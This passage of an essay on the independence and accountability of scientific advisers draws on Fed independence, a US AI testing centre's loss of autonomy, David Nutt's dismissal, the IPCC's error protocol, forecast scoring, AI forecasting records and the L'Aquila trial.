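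The usual argument for this bargain is that politicians facing an election will want lower interest rates than are good for the country in the long run. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that between 1955 and 1988 countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Independence may not have caused the low inflation, since countries that dislike inflation may also choose independent central banks. Thomas Drechsel (2024) partly avoided this problem by studying presidents' personal contacts with Fed officials. He estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Richard Nixon's would raise prices by more than 8 percent.

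In August 2025 President Donald Trump, who had been demanding much lower interest rates, announced the removal of Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. No president had tried to remove a Fed governor before. The stated cause was an allegation that Cook had made false statements in mortgage applications in 2021, before joining the Fed. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued. In September a federal judge blocked the removal, finding that "cause" probably meant conduct in office and that Cook had not had a proper chance to respond. An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, so Cook voted at the Fed's meeting that week. The Supreme Court let Cook stay while it considered the case, which it heard in January 2026.

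That month Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, revealed that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the Fed and threatened a criminal indictment over his testimony to Congress about building renovations. In a video, Powell said the real reason was that the Fed had not set rates as the president wished. If Powell was right, officials had used the Fed's side of the bargain against it, and a chair who could be prosecuted over testimony has good reason to tell Congress as little as possible.

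The head of another agency had much less protection. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the US employment figures, reported weak hiring and sharply reduced its earlier estimates. Within hours, Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. The commissioner has a four-year term, but the president can end it early. However the courts interpret "for cause", that requirement allowed Cook to challenge her removal before a judge, and she was still voting weeks after Trump tried to remove her. Governors still face pressure, since they now know that an unpopular vote might lead somebody to search through their old mortgage papers.

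### The US government's AI testing centre

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the US government, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the center to stop publishing assessments of leading models. A director hired in April had lasted only days, and the next resigned after a few months.

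On 19 August the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the revision dropped commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration. Wyden (2026), a senator from Oregon, wrote that it also removed explicit prohibitions on political interference. He listed NIST, the centre's parent body, among the agencies at stake. In COPAFS's *Request to Reconsider Specific Revisions to the Department of Commerce Scientific Integrity* (2026), twenty organisations, including the American Statistical Association, asked for the ban and explicit whistleblower protections to be restored. These letters are mainly about economic and census statistics, but the policy covers the whole department.

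Then the centre's lines of authority changed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, cited two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

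The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Its statement said that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure American leadership. According to Reuters, a White House official had been more direct in October, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

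That explanation is plausible. During the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, the department that issued the order couldn't show that it had based the order on the centre's own tests. Some people also expect a closer connection to bring the centre more attention and money. It could use both, since its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

But none of this requires the centre to stop publishing. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry, and outsiders can't tell whether this happens while no reports come out. SAGE's minutes did come out during the pandemic, though late. Testers who report to the White House and publish their methods and results on a fixed schedule would be easier to trust than testers who report to NIST and publish nothing.

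Congress could offer the centre terms like a central bank's: a mandate in law, a director whom the president can remove only for cause, a publication schedule with a narrow exception for dangerous details, and regular testimony. Legislators would find the centre's performance harder to judge, because they can compare inflation with a target but there is no agreed number for the safety of AI models. They would have to judge the centre by the quality of its tests. But its independence would be easier to justify than the Fed's. Critics of independent central banks object that unelected people make decisions affecting everyone's income, while the centre's test results would not bind ministers or presidents, who could ignore them.

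### David Nutt's dismissal

David Nutt, a British psychopharmacologist, publicly disagreed with the government while he chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises it on how severely the law should treat each drug. In early 2009 he published an article comparing ecstasy with horse riding. He estimated that riding causes serious harm about once in every 350 rides, and ecstasy about once in every 10,000 uses. Jacqui Smith, then home secretary, demanded an apology, and Nutt apologised. The government had also moved cannabis into a stricter legal class against the council's advice.

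That October a research centre published a lecture in which Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. Alan Johnson, the new home secretary, dismissed him the next day, saying that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". Five other members resigned over the following fortnight, and cannabis stayed in the stricter class.

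Johnson was partly right. How the law should treat cannabis depends on more than its harmfulness, and ministers may reasonably worry about an official adviser who keeps campaigning after losing the argument. But Nutt was mostly repeating his council's advice, with the evidence, in an academic lecture. If advisers can't do that, the public may not find out that the government has rejected their advice, and may assume that the policy is based on it. Nutt's comparison of harms was within his expertise, but he could have labelled his objection to the policy more clearly as an opinion.

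Senior scientists responded with a set of principles for treating independent advice, and the government issued its own in March 2010. Under the government's principles, advisers should be free from political interference and free to publish their research and to explain their advice in public even when that advice conflicts with policy. They should respect the government's right to consider other factors, and say in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should give public reasons when they reject scientific advice.

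An earlier draft had asked ministers and advisers to work towards a "shared position". Scientists objected that this would stop advisers from disagreeing with ministers, and the government removed the phrase. It kept a sentence saying that neither side should undermine mutual trust, which a home secretary in Johnson's position could still use to justify dismissing an adviser. Unlike Cook, an adviser dismissed on those grounds would have no obvious way to have a judge decide whether the minister was right.

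### Four options, in order

An adviser under pressure has four main options, each harder to undo than the one before. People will take a resignation or a disclosure more seriously if the adviser has already tried the milder steps.

| Option | What it costs | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct the record** | Goodwill, and occasionally the post | Whenever someone misstates the advice in a way that could affect a decision |
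| **Record a dissent** | Friction with colleagues, perhaps for a document that nobody reads for years | When the panel or employer states its view honestly, but the adviser thinks it is wrong about something important |
| **Resign** | Income, access and influence, which may pass to a more compliant successor | When the milder steps have failed, and staying would make the advice look more independent than it is |
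| **Disclose confidential information** | Possibly a lawsuit or prosecution, and less willingness among developers to share evidence with anyone | When serious harm is likely, the people with authority won't act, and disclosure would reduce the harm |

Some advisers risk much more than others by speaking out. Nutt lost an unpaid post but kept his university chair, and he soon founded an independent committee on drugs. A junior employee at a testing centre may lose a salary and a security clearance, so it is reasonable to expect the most senior advisers to speak first. Anyone who resigns should give the reason in public, because an unexplained departure looks like a career move.

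The last option needs the most care. The disclosure should go first to a body that can act on it, such as a regulator or an attorney general, and include only what that body needs. An employee who believed the unnamed cryptographic weaknesses were more urgent than the companies admitted could tell a legislative committee with security clearance. Posting the mathematics online would create the danger the employee wanted to prevent.

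Suppose Petrie's ministry announces that "independent tests have proved Marlow's filter secure". Petrie should write to the ministry that day, ask it to say that the filter blocked 200 test attacks and could still miss 1.5 percent of similar ones, and publish the correction if the ministry hasn't done so by the end of the week. If the ministry corrects the announcement but approves the model against Petrie's advice, a written dissent is enough, because the decision belongs to the minister. If the ministry keeps citing Petrie's tests as proof, Petrie should resign as a witness and explain why.

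Suppose Marlow's engineers show Petrie, under the confidentiality agreement, that criminals are already getting past the filter, and Marlow refuses to tell the ministry. Petrie should warn Marlow first, then tell the ministry that the filter is failing, without describing the technique. This would probably break the agreement, and a law that protects only employees wouldn't protect Petrie. Petrie should have dealt with this before the first test by refusing to sign without a clause allowing evaluators to report serious danger to the authorities.

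## Correcting errors and answering for advice

Some advice turns out to be wrong or goes out of date, and ministers can rarely tell without help. Advisers therefore owe the people who relied on them corrections and some way to judge how good their advice has been over the years. Climate scientists have the most detailed procedure for corrections, and the Bank of England now publishes a thorough account of how its forecasts turned out.

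### The Himalayan glacier error

In 2007 the IPCC's report on the impacts of climate change put a "very high" likelihood on Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence predicted that they would still cover 100,000 square kilometres that year. According to Scientific American's *Shades of "Gray Literature"*, at least three reviewers, including the government of India, had challenged the passage in draft, and one had pointed out the contradiction, but both sentences stayed in the published report.

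Few people noticed the mistake until November 2009, when a discussion among scientists led Graham Cogley, a Canadian glaciologist, to look up the sources. MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010) reports that Cogley found a *New Scientist* news story about an unpublished study and an article estimating that the glaciers could shrink to a fifth of their area by 2350.

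The IPCC (2010) responded on 20 January with a one-page statement. Its leaders conceded that a paragraph in a 938-page volume relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and expressed regret for the lapse. But the statement doesn't mention 2035 or give a better date, so officials planning water supplies in India or Pakistan could learn that something was wrong but not what to believe instead.

That March the UN and the IPCC's chair asked the science academies to review the IPCC's procedures. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) notes that reviewers had sent 90,000 comments on the drafts. Harold Shapiro, the economist who led the review, inferred that the comments might have overwhelmed the authors. The council recommended that review editors pick out the most important objections for authors to answer, and that a small executive committee approve minor corrections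 between the IPCC's annual sessions. It also wanted the IPCC to respond faster to reports of errors. According to the IPCC (2010), its bureau had discussed a protocol for corrections in May, three months before the council reported.

The mistake didn't affect the IPCC's main findings or appear in its summary for policymakers. It was still damaging, partly because it came to light soon after hackers published climate scientists' emails. Polls that year showed that confidence in climate science had fallen in Britain and the United States.

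### The IPCC's error protocol

The IPCC (2011) adopted its protocol in May 2011 and amended it in 2013. For an error in a chapter, it works as follows:

1. Anyone can report a suspected error to the secretariat by email, giving the chapter, page and line, as the IPCC's *Error Protocol* page explains. Staff log the claim and forward it to the current co-chairs of the working group responsible.
2. The co-chairs and their bureau decide whether the claim deserves action. If they agree that it doesn't, the secretariat tells the person who reported it and closes the case.
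3. Otherwise they consult the chapter's lead authors. If the authors accept that they made an error, they write a correction, with outside experts if necessary, and the bureau approves it.
4. If the authors deny the error, they explain why in writing, and a small review group checks their reasoning. If the group finds an error and can't agree a correction with the authors, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three independent experts to evaluate the claim.
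5. If the parties still can't agree, the chair signs a "contested erratum", which reports the claim and leaves it for a later assessment to resolve.
6. Before the IPCC posts any correction, the co-chairs check whether it affects the summary for policymakers. A change to the summary needs approval from governments or from an executive committee acting for them.

The contested erratum is a particularly good idea because readers can learn about a dispute without waiting for the authors to concede. But the procedure is slow. Its time limits allow eight months for a disputed claim, and some steps have no limit. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than triple in eight months. The tracking system is also on a protected website, so the public can't tell how many claims the IPCC has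 rejected, or why.

The protocol covers only factual errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, not new findings or differences of opinion. AI assessments don't make this distinction as clearly. Bengio and colleagues published two shorter updates to their report in late 2025, and they begin the 2026 edition with a page of developments since the 2025 edition. For example, agents can now complete half-hour coding tasks, up from under 10 minutes. But the page doesn't identify anything the earlier edition got wrong. A legislator who relied on that edition would want to know whether a figure was mistaken or only outdated, because a mistake casts doubt on whatever else came from the same source.

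The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises to update its July report throughout the year and acknowledges that any snapshot of the field "requires a commitment to revision". An easy first correction would be the misused "unilateral" in the report's disclaimer. Under the IPCC's protocol, support staff could fix such an error without convening a committee. AI panels could copy the simplest parts of that protocol, starting with an address for reporting errors, and add a public log that labels each change as a correction or an update. They should aim to resolve most reported errors within weeks.

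### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is harder to correct than a date, because an adviser who gave 90 percent to something that didn't happen may only have been unlucky. Forecasters therefore judge one another over many predictions, often with the *Brier score*:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.9², or 0.81, while a 60 percent forecast scores 0.36. If the event does happen, the scores are 0.01 and 0.16. Someone who says 50 percent every time, favoring neither outcome, always scores 0.25, so an adviser with a higher average would have scored better by doing the same.

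Suppose two advisers each make ten forecasts. One always says 90 percent and the other always says 60 percent.

| | Average score if nine events happen | Average score if six events happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser who says 90 percent** | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| **Adviser who says 60 percent** | 0.18 | 0.24 |

A confident adviser scores better only if events justify the confidence. Advisers can't expect to gain by exaggerating. One who believes an event has a 70 percent probability, and says so, should expect an average score of 0.21. Saying 90 percent to sound more decisive would worsen the expected score to 0.25.

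Advisers' scores can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Advice can also change the outcome. For example, nobody can score Ferguson and colleagues' forecast of 510,000 Covid-19 deaths without control measures, because the government then imposed them. An adviser who makes a conditional forecast should state the condition clearly enough that people can check whether it held.

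### The Bernanke review

In late 2022 British inflation reached 11.1 percent, more than 8 percentage points above what the Bank of England had forecast in mid-2021. The Bank's board asked Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared the Bank's forecasts with those of six other central banks and found that accuracy had worsened to a similar degree at all of them. The errors were probably inevitable, given the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

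Bernanke still found serious problems. Some key software was out of date, and staff tended to build each forecast by adjusting the previous one, which could hide deeper flaws in their models. He advised the Bank to have staff trace significant errors to their sources, especially errors that unexpected shocks did not explain.

Bernanke also recommended abolishing the Bank's shaded fan charts, arguing that they had weak conceptual foundations and received little public attention. He suggested that the Bank instead describe the risks in words and publish its record of forecasting errors, with an analysis of recent ones and any steps taken to fix their causes.

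The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of his recommendations, but it has kept the fan charts. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) explained in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep them "for now" but base them on past forecast errors, and that policymakers would describe the balance of risks in words instead of adjusting the charts. This is a sensible compromise, because the width of the fan now shows readers how far off the Bank's forecasts have usually been. The advice to retire the charts was a prominent theme in the reactions that Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected from economists who follow the Bank.

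In January 2026 the Bank of England began publishing evaluations of its own forecasts. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compared each forecast with alternatives that used only the data available at the time. Staff also recalculated what the Bank would have forecast in 2021 had it known about later shocks. Energy prices explained about half of the peak error in the inflation forecasts, and other global factors explained most of the rest. Over the past decade, the Bank's forecasts had been at least as accurate as the average outside forecaster's.

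The staff also reported failures that shocks couldn't fully explain. Their inflation and wage forecasts after 2022 were repeatedly too low, and they had overestimated unemployment since 2015. The staff were evaluating their own work, but published the code so outsiders could check it.

Forecasters who discover an error in one direction sometimes go on to err in the other. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by one of the Bank's rate-setters, describes a year of such errors, beginning in February 2025, in which inflation kept coming in lower than forecast and unemployment higher. Taylor partly blames the Bank's practice of assuming that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets, which has been a poor guide.

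Taylor also discusses the Bank's decision in April 2026 to publish three scenarios for the economy and no central forecast, which had last happened in May 2020. The scenarios were useful for thinking about risks, but nobody could score them because the Bank hadn't said how likely any of them was. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) has a central projection again, alongside two scenarios.

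The rate-setters also answer individually to Parliament, which can question them and judge what they say, as Bovens's test requires. In August the same rate-setter sent MPs a written account of the year (Taylor 2026, *Report to the Treasury Select Committee*). No AI adviser has a comparable annual duty to explain to legislators how earlier advice turned out.

### AI researchers' own record

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed about 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but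 not the direction.

That is a reasonable defence of the forecast, since AI has become very good at reading many kinds of scan. It doesn't justify the advice, which also assumed that radiologists do little besides read scans and that demand for scans wouldn't grow. Hinton was an expert on neural networks, not hospital staffing. American doctors need about five years to train as radiologists after medical school, so if hospitals had followed the advice, they would have started to run short of radiologists in about 2021.

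Forecasts of what AI models can do, by contrast, have often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how models would score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13 percent by June 2022, but it was 50 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern when it scored part of its 2022 tournament, the one that produced the extinction estimates of 3 and 0.38 percent. By 2025 it could check forecasts about four tests of AI:

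| What AI models achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent gives a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible, and the specialists' 8.6 percent gives 0.84. Specialists did better on all four questions but still thought each result unlikely. Across all the subjects scored so far, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's short-term accuracy also had no clear relationship with their estimates of extinction risk, so the scores don't show which group's estimate of that risk is better.

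Underestimates can matter for policy as much as false alarms. In a later study, the institute asked biology and biosecurity specialists when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level when evaluators tested it in spring 2025. The specialists had also estimated that such abilities would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. A health ministry that relied on their dates would have prepared for the higher risk about five years late.

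The best-known forecast in AI policy is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and far surpasses human abilities by the end of that year. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have been unusually open about revising the forecast in AI 2027. In November 2025 he wrote that their estimates had been later than 2027 even when they published, and that "around 2030" was now a better summary. In December their new model moved the forecast for the full automation of coding to the early 2030s, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In February 2026 they compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In September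 Kokotajlo told the Senate there was a 50 percent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, which suggests that the date has since moved closer again.

It is reasonable to change an estimate this often in a field that moves so fast. The mistake was the title, which many readers took as the authors' best estimate and which no later revision could change. A politician who read the scenario in 2025 may never have seen the updates. Advisers should therefore send corrections directly to the people they advised, as well as posting them online.

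### The L'Aquila trial

Italian prosecutors brought criminal charges against a group of earthquake experts over their advice. In early 2009 hundreds of small tremors shook the city of L'Aquila, and a local technician caused alarm by claiming he could predict earthquakes from radon gas. On 31 March the government's Major Risks Commission met in the city for about an hour. Its minutes record the seismologist Enzo Boschi's view that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out.

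But Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, reasoning that seismologists reject. He also agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. No scientist on the commission publicly corrected him. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people.

Relatives testified that some of the victims had stayed indoors that night because of the official reassurance, although local families traditionally went outside after strong tremors. The prosecutors accused the experts of assessing the risk carelessly and misleading the public. Much of the foreign press wrongly reported that the charge was failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 a judge convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court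 acquitted the scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld those decisions a year later.

No scientist went to prison, and only De Bernardinis, the official who had reassured people, remained convicted. The appeals court separated what he told the public from what the scientists had said in the meeting. A prompt public correction might have saved lives and spared the scientists a trial. Better records would also have helped, since the members signed the minutes only after the earthquake.

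The case doesn't show that prosecution improves advice, and it gives only weak evidence that it makes advice worse. The commission's president and several colleagues resigned after the 2012 verdict. Three months later, a warning based on the commission's advice led thousands of people in Tuscany to spend a night outdoors, and no earthquake followed. The commission may have been protecting itself, or it may have been right to warn of a real but small risk.

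### Do sanctions make advisers defensive?

An adviser who fears punishment has a reason to warn about everything, because a missed disaster can lead to a trial and people soon forget false alarms. Others may decline to advise at all. Medicine provides some evidence for this worry. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, 93 percent admitted to practising defensively, for instance by ordering unnecessary tests. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) found that active-duty patients in American military hospitals, where they can't sue, received about 5 percent less intensive treatment, with no measurable harm to their health.

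Advisers who never face consequences have their own failings. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over roughly two decades. On average, the experts barely beat chance and did worse than simple statistical rules. The experts journalists consulted most were especially overconfident. When events proved experts wrong, many insisted that they had almost been right or had only the timing wrong. Hinton gave the same kind of explanation about radiologists, though his may well be true.

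Most of the evidence on both sides is about people other than scientific advisers, but Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review of experiments suggests how to reconcile the two sides. People thought more carefully when they knew in advance that they would have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinions they didn't know, but when they had to defend a position they had already taken, they mostly held to it more firmly. Judging people by how they reached a decision also tended to work better than judging them only by the result.

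This supports holding other advisers to the central bankers' rule, which punishes misconduct but not honest mistakes. An adviser whose forecast fails should publish the forecast's score and explain what went wrong. An adviser who discovers a serious mistake and doesn't correct it should lose the position. Criminal penalties should be reserved for fraud or recklessly endangering people. A court should judge the adviser by the information available at the time, as the IPCC does when deciding what counts as an error. The EU panel's dismissal rules don't cover refusing to correct a mistake, so they would need to be extended.

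### What an accountable record contains

To judge an adviser's conduct fairly, people need to know what the adviser said at the time. The Covid-19 Inquiry could assess SAGE's advice years later partly because SAGE had kept minutes. AI advisers need to keep a record of the question, their advice, their confidence in it, the evidence, their interests, the date and any later corrections.

Joan Petrie's warning about the Marlow filter could have the following record, if Petrie had added a probability to the note that Friday.

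| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Question asked** | Does the new way round Marlow's filter give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere? |
| **Advice** | Probably. No view on whether to take the model down |
| **Confidence** | 70 percent |
| **Evidence** | One repeat of the technique, in which the model found four flaws in a bank's software. No tests of other models yet |
| **Interests** | 3,000 shares in Fenwick, a competitor. Full declaration attached |
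| **Date** | Friday 11 December 2026, 6 p.m. |
| **Later corrections** | Sunday 13 December, 11 a.m. Two older models found all four flaws. Warning withdrawn. Brier score 0.49 |

A score of 0.49 looks bad, but one forecast proves little, and Petrie corrected it within two days. After 30 such entries, the ministry could compare Petrie with other advisers who had answered the same questions. The ministry should keep the record itself, because an adviser could be tempted to leave out failures. It can delay publishing sensitive entries as long as it records them at the time.

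No AI body appears to publish all seven items for each piece of advice.

| Body | What it publishes or must publish | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| **METR** | Dated tests with methods, error ranges and funding policy, and notices when a measurement becomes unreliable | Developers can redact some of the evidence |
| **EU scientific panel** | Members' interests, and its alerts, opinions and recommendations | The rules for alerts don't require a level of confidence |
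| ***International AI Safety Report*** | Dated editions with sources and the writers' institutions | The list of changes doesn't separate mistakes from new developments |
| **UN scientific panel** | A dated report with sources and a list of donors | Members' declarations are private, and the main findings have no grades of confidence |
| **US testing centre** | Little, if reports that officials told it to stop publishing assessments are right | Most of the record |

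METR comes closest, although it is a private nonprofit with no duty to keep a record for any government. The EU panel has the best rules on paper and could fill its main gap by stating in each alert how sure its members are.

Informal advice usually leaves no record. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, included a 10^26 threshold, but its text doesn't show who first suggested that number, how confident they were, or what evidence they had. Legislators could easily fix this. After a call with a researcher, an aide could write down the seven items in an email and ask the researcher to check them that day.
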